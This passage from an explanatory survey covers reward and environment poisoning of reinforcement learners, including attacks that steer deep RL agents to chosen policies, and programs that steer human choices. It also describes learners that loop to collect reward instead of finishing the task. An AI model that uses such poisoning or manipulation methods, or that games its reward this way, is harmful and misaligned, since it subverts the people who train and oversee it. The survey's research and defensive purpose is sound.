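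The proof is also weaker when the largest margin is exactly zero, because it then covers only altered rewards that are fixed weighted sums of the features. It does not rule out a teacher whose rewards change over time or do not depend on the features. The option at (0.5, 0.5) has a largest margin of zero, because if its reward stays at 0.65, the teacher can at best make all three options equal. In this example, the comparison of LinUCB's scores rules out these other teachers for that learner, because it holds for any rewards, but there is no such argument for linear MDPs in general.

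A teacher who does not know the environment has to estimate the margin from data. The method first alters rewards even for target actions, so that the learner follows the target and provides data about it. It then penalises other actions instead, while temporarily correcting for the earlier changes. A theorem bounds the total cost at order T^(3/4), but only if both stages find a positive margin, the learner uses a particular kind of optimistic model, and several other conditions hold. If either stage fails, another method may still be able to teach the target, so the evidence that a target cannot be taught in an unknown environment is experimental.

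### What happens after the teacher stops

A sublinear cost means the teacher intervenes less and less often, but it may still have to stay for as long as the learner keeps learning. None of these theorems describes what happens if the teacher leaves.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a Q-learner may not keep a taught policy after the teacher leaves. They prove that, in the long run, the learner's estimates are within Δ/(1 − γ) of the original Q-values, wherever the estimates started. Without the teacher, Δ is zero and the taught Q-table is only a starting point. If the learner keeps trying every action and its learning rate does not shrink too fast, its estimates return to the original values and it goes back to its original best policy.

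This can happen quickly. In the earlier example, a single reward of 11 raised the child's estimate for homework to 1.1, just above television's 1. If homework then earns nothing, the estimate falls to 0.99 after one more afternoon, and the child returns to television. A reward of 110 would have raised the estimate to 11, but the child would still return to television after 23 unrewarded afternoons of homework. A reward ten times larger again would delay the return by about 22 more afternoons.

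Penalties can have a longer effect, because the learner avoids the experience that would correct its estimate. Suppose the teacher has lowered a child's estimate for television to −1, while the estimate for homework is at its true value of 0. The child will do homework forever if it never explores, but if it tries television one afternoon in ten, it will learn that television is better after seven tries, or about 70 afternoons.

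A learner that explores less over time can take much longer. Suppose the ε-greedy bandit learner explores with probability 20/t and the target gives 0.4. The teacher has kept the rival's average at 0.3 for 10,000 steps, during which the learner tried the rival about 92 times. If the rival then gives its true reward of 0.9, the learner needs 19 more tries to bring the rival's average above 0.4. Those tries take about 57,000 steps because the learner now explores so rarely.

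A learner with a regret guarantee for changing rewards, such as Exp3, has to respond sooner. After 10,000 steps at 0.3, the rival's total is 1,000 behind the target's. Once the teacher leaves, the rival gains 0.5 per step on the target, so it catches up after 2,000 steps. From then on, the learner's regret grows by 0.5 each time it chooses the target, so it can't keep choosing the target for long without violating its guarantee.

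The behaviour can last without a teacher if the original rewards support it, as they do when two hunters have both learned to choose Stag. But the child keeps doing homework only if they stop learning or never discover that television is enjoyable again.

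## Do the results hold for deep networks and for people?

The guarantees so far cover learners that keep a table, fit known features or have a proven limit on their regret. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms store a policy or Q-values in a neural network, and the popular ones have no such guarantee on realistic tasks. People have none either, so the evidence for both comes from experiments.

### Assuming that a deep network learns well

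*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) replaces the missing guarantee with the assumption that, in any fixed environment, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy and takes nearly optimal actions on most steps. The teacher can then penalise certain actions by a fixed rule, as with no-regret learners, and let the learner adapt to the altered task. The teacher doesn't need to know the algorithm, the rewards or the transitions.

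The teacher here is an attacker who wants the learner to perform badly and doesn't mind how. The attacker starts from a randomly generated policy and uses one of two rules. The first penalises actions close to the ones that policy would take. In a maze with walls, this probably rules out the only way forward at some junction, so the learner never gets out. In an open field, the learner would take another route. The second rule therefore penalises everything except the random policy's actions, so that the learner wanders.

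Xu and colleagues tested both rules on eight simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a robot run. The learners used DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and two versions of deep Q-learning (DQN). The attacker could change the reward on 0.5% to 20% of steps, and the total change in an episode had to stay below the difference between the best and worst possible scores. A single change could still be large, because the researchers set it above the range of average rewards per step.

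They scored each attack by the best policy the learner had at any check during training, averaged over 10 runs. This measure is demanding because even one good policy counts against the attacker. Both rules usually lowered the score considerably. Changes at random times mostly had little effect, so which actions were penalised mattered as well as the amount.

The attacks failed in a few cases, including one against a version of DQN learning to land a spacecraft in the LunarLander task. The researchers suggest that this learner may not have met their assumption. That would fit the theory, in which a poor learner is also hard to redirect.

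### Teaching a deep network a chosen policy

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attempt to teach a learner one particular policy, which is a more specific goal than making it fail. They again do so without knowing the algorithm or the task. If the learner chooses from a short list of actions, their teacher penalises every action other than the target equally. If actions are continuous, such as how hard to bend a joint, the penalty grows with the distance from the target action.

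The learner can tell from the gradual penalty which way to move. Xu and Singh also tried a flat penalty for every action outside a small zone around the target, which worked much less well. A learner far from that zone loses the same amount whether it moves closer or further away.

Their measure of success is the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions throughout training, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the learner chooses from a short list of actions, this is the share of steps on which it misses the target action. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over 10 runs. An expert target is a policy that performs very well at the original task.

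| Task and learner | Target | Distance without a teacher | Distance with a teacher | Largest change per step | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 5 | 1.20 |
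| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 30 | 9.0 |

Some of the budgets that Xu and Singh call limited are large compared with the rewards in the task. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the expert scores 4,622, or about 4.6 per step over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The teacher changed the rewards by an average of 9 per step, almost twice as much, and the learner's actions still differed substantially from the target. In CartPole, where each step gives a reward of 1, the teacher changed the rewards by an average of 1.2 to teach the expert policy.

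The results on Acrobot, in which the learner swings up a jointed arm, match the theory most closely. The learner took few off-target steps, and the average change to the reward was less than half the size of the ordinary reward of −1 per step. On the other tasks, much of the success came from a large budget. The distances include the early part of training, when any learner makes mistakes, so the final policies may have been closer to the target than the averages indicate.

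Random target policies were the easiest to teach in all four tasks. One possible reason is that a randomly generated network may take similar actions in many states, while a skilled policy has to change its actions quickly and precisely. If so, it is easier to teach a deep learner a simple bad policy than a skilled one.

The experiments also reproduced two effects from the theory of simpler learners. When the largest allowed penalty was too small, the learner sometimes behaved almost as if there were no teacher, as a Q-learner does below its threshold. When the teacher ran out of budget, the learner stayed near the target for a long time before slowly drifting away, because it rarely tried the penalised actions. A teacher who also raised the rewards for target actions used some of the budget on every step and ran out much sooner, and the learner then immediately received true rewards that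 conflicted with what it had been taught.

### Does knowing the algorithm help?

A teacher who can intervene only occasionally has to decide when. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attacker that uses a model of the learner to decide. After each batch of experience, the attacker simulates the learner's next update with and without its changes to the batch, and saves its budget for the batches where the two resulting policies differ most. The budget limits both the number of batches it can change and the size of the changes in each.

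Sun and colleagues tested this method on four policy-gradient algorithms and five tasks. In almost every case, it reduced the learner's reward more than making the same kind of changes at random times. It also got learners in CartPole and LunarLander to adopt a simple target policy of always going right.

Changes in random directions sometimes helped the learner. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the environment. In their example, an attacker that considers only immediate rewards might steer the learner towards the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action leads to a state with a much higher reward several steps later.

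In the black-box version, the attacker knows the learner's algorithm but cannot see its network. The attacker therefore trains an imitation of the learner on the same data and plans against that. This was less effective than planning against the real network, so success in these experiments depended on having an accurate model of the learner.

Xu and Singh compared the two approaches on one task, a simulated swimmer trained with PPO. Their method, which uses no model of the learner, was about as effective as the white-box version of Sun and colleagues' method and ran about 50 times faster. Each target policy took the same action in every state, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model of the learner would help with harder targets.

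### Changing the terrain or the wind

In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) study a teacher that changes the physical environment but not the rewards. The teacher is itself a reinforcement learner and, like M-FOS, treats the other learner's training as its environment. A neural network condenses the learner's recent path into a short list of numbers. The teacher looks for changes that bring these numbers closer to those for the target path, while keeping the changes small.

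In a grid with hills, the teacher changed the height of the ground to make the learner walk along the border instead of taking the best route. Q-learning and Sarsa agents had learned the whole target policy after 500 episodes, while an agent that updated only at the end of each episode had learned 80% of it. The teacher had to change the terrain a great deal, by between 40% and 54% overall, apparently as a share of the largest change possible.

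In LunarLander, the teacher adjusted the wind once every 80 episodes to make the spacecraft hover near a flag instead of landing. A DQN learner did this within two adjustments and a PPO learner within three, but a basic policy-gradient learner needed 10, probably because it updates less often. A teacher trained only on DQN or only on PPO could also teach the other two learners.

The teacher therefore doesn't need an exact model of the learner, but it needs a lot of practice. In the grid world, training took about 300 practice lessons, each with a fresh learner, or 800 when the teacher put more weight on keeping its changes small. Training took about 23 hours, while using the finished strategy took 30 seconds. Someone with only one learner and no similar learners to practise on could not train a teacher this way.

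The LunarLander results also rely on a weak measure of success. The researchers counted a lesson as successful if the learner's path was at least 90% similar to the desired path, measured with the teacher's own condensed numbers. Training rewarded the teacher for raising this same similarity, so an error in the condensed numbers could make a failed lesson count as a success. In the grid world, the researchers checked the learner's actions directly.

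These experiments with deep networks date from 2020 to 2023 and use small simulated tasks. The networks in Sun and colleagues' study had two layers of 64 units, far smaller than the language models in the opponent-shaping experiments. The more recent tests in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) also used simulated control tasks. In those tests, whether a target was teachable varied from run to run, so success on one trained network is weak evidence about the next.

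### Directing people's choices

People are harder to model than a known algorithm, and psychologists disagree about how people learn from rewards. *From Choice Architecture to Choice Engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test rival models in practice. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and sees only whether the chosen option gives a reward. The designer wants the participant to choose one of them, the target, as often as possible, and decides on which trials each option will give a reward. Each option must have a reward on exactly 25 trials, so the designer cannot make the target better overall and has to rely on timing.

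Suppose a person has come to choose the target nine times out of ten, and the designer places all 25 of the other option's rewards in that period. The person will collect only two or three of them, so the other option will look much worse than it is. The designer has to use some of the target's rewards early to create this preference and keep enough to maintain it. The number needed for each depends on how quickly people learn and forget, and on how often they return to the other option. A schedule based on the wrong model could place the other option's rewards just when people return to it.

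In *Behavior Engineering Using Quantitative Reinforcement Learning Models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), the most effective schedule came from a quantitative model called CATIE, and it did better than schedules that designers had based on general psychological principles. CATIE assumes that people judge an option by what followed similar sequences of outcomes in the past, respond to trends, tend to repeat their last choice and sometimes explore. All the designers had the same budget, and a schedule fixed in advance cannot react to what the participant does, so the advantage had to come from a better model of the learner.

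Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, learned a model from data by training a neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer this simulated person, and tested the program on real people. In a two-option task with equal numbers of rewards for both options, the program got people to choose the target option about 70% of the time.

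The same approach made people commit more errors in a task where they had to respond to some symbols but not others. It also worked in a trust game, where the program's goal could be either its own profit or a fair split. Unlike a designer with a fixed schedule, the program responded to each choice as it was made. Its success came from combining this feedback with a learned model. It did most of its trial and error on the simulated person, so it didn't need long experiments on the people it was steering.

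### People as teachers

A person who teaches with rewards also has to assume something about the learner. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked people to train a simulated dog to go home through a garden. The garden is a row of four tiles with the door at the right-hand end, and the dog starts on the tile next to the door. It must learn to go right from every tile, including those it would never visit on its way home, so the teacher must first lure it to the far end and then undo that lesson, much as NavTeach sometimes does.

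An optimal teacher who can see the dog's Q-table needs 11 steps on average for every learning rate and discount factor, because the teacher can adjust its rewards to compensate. If people knew the update rule and planned perfectly, they would find all of these dogs equally easy to train.

They did not. Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people online and analysed the results of 749. Each participant trained three dogs of one type, with 40 steps per dog, and gave feedback between −1 and 1 after every move. The ranges in the table cover two groups, one of which could preview how each possible reward would change the dog's estimates.

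| How the dog learns | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Considers only the immediate reward (discount factor 0) | 47–51% |
| Discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Adds up all past rewards for each action | 30–33% |
| Averages all past rewards for each action | 26–27% |

The four dogs with a discount factor had a learning rate of 0.9, so they responded strongly to the latest reward. The last dog in the table ignores later rewards, like the first one, and differs from it only in how fast it learns. Suppose the teacher has rewarded a dog three times with 1 for going left and now wants to discourage it. With a learning rate of 0.9, one punishment of −1 lowers the estimate from about 1 to −0.8. A dog that averages or adds up its rewards needs four punishments before its estimate falls below zero. This slow response is a serious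 handicap in a task where the teacher has to reverse its earlier lessons.

Dogs with a high discount factor cause a different problem. Suppose the teacher gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away, and the lesson ends when the dog reaches the door. A dog that considers only the immediate reward walks to the door. But for a dog one step from the door with a discount factor of 0.9, reaching it is worth 1, while walking back and forth forever is worth about 2.1. Like the bicycle agent that rode in circles, this dog gets more reward by avoiding the goal.

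*People Teaching with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho and others, 2019) distinguishes between feedback as a message and feedback as a reward to collect. A person would understand praise for a step forward and mild disapproval for a step back as both meaning "go home", but the dog treats them as quantities to collect. Chuang and colleagues report that participants in the 2019 study failed to teach simple learners to follow a path through a grid of nine squares. The learners often found loops with a positive total reward and never completed the task. Earlier work by Ho and others found a similar habit in demonstrations, where people add actions that are unnecessary for the task but informative for the observer.

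Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume the learner is short-sighted and responds quickly to feedback. The results fit this, but mistakes also do the least harm with such a learner, because the next reward overwrites them. People might therefore do best with it even if they had no clear idea of how it learned.

Repeated feedback explains more of the participants' success than an accurate model does. When the researchers randomly reordered each participant's move-by-move feedback, none of the simulated dogs learned the task, so participants must have adapted to what the dog was doing. Letting participants preview a reward's effect saved a few steps but did not significantly change the success rate.

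Successful participants took between 21 and 25 steps on average, about twice the optimal teacher's average of 11. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, which they attributed to luck, but the optimal teacher's average includes lucky short lessons too.

### A learner that tells the teacher what it knows

If people have the wrong model of a learner, the learner can try to correct it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* tests this with a robot that learns how to set a table. The teacher shows it two arrangements and says which is better, and each pair rules out some of the reward functions the robot still considers. As in the earlier cut-off problem, a robot that chose the pairs itself could at best expect each one to halve the possibilities. A teacher can pick a pair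 that rules out, say, three-quarters of them. But if someone else has already taught the robot the same thing, the pair rules out nothing new.

In this method, the robot shows the teacher a pair of its own before each turn. In the simple version, the pair summarises what the robot believes on average. In the other version, the robot keeps track of what the teacher probably thinks the robot knows and picks the true statement that most corrects that impression. For example, if the teacher hasn't heard that the robot already puts the cup on the right, the robot says so, and the teacher can move on to something new.

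The simulations used four teachers who took turns and did not see each other's lessons. With 30 features, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 48 rounds to reach a good approximation of the true reward. It needed 24 rounds with teachers who always knew its current beliefs, and 33 with teachers who knew only their own lessons. Corrective statements reduced the 33 rounds to about 29. The simple summaries stopped helping at 20 or more features.

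The benefit was smaller with real people. 101 participants took turns teaching the robot with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the true reward with corrective statements than with none, by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. If those differences are normally distributed, about 62% of people would do better with the statements than without them. The advantage over simple summaries was 0.24 standard deviations.

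The number of rounds was the same in every condition, so the gain came from giving the teacher a more accurate model. However, the final result also includes the second teacher's lessons. In the participants' own rounds, corrective statements reduced the robot's errors more than no statements did, but not significantly more than simple summaries. The second teacher was perfect and always knew what the robot believed, unlike a family teaching a household robot. The published analysis leaves out the rounds in which the robot asked questions, so only the simulations support the claim that teaching is faster than answering the robot's questions.
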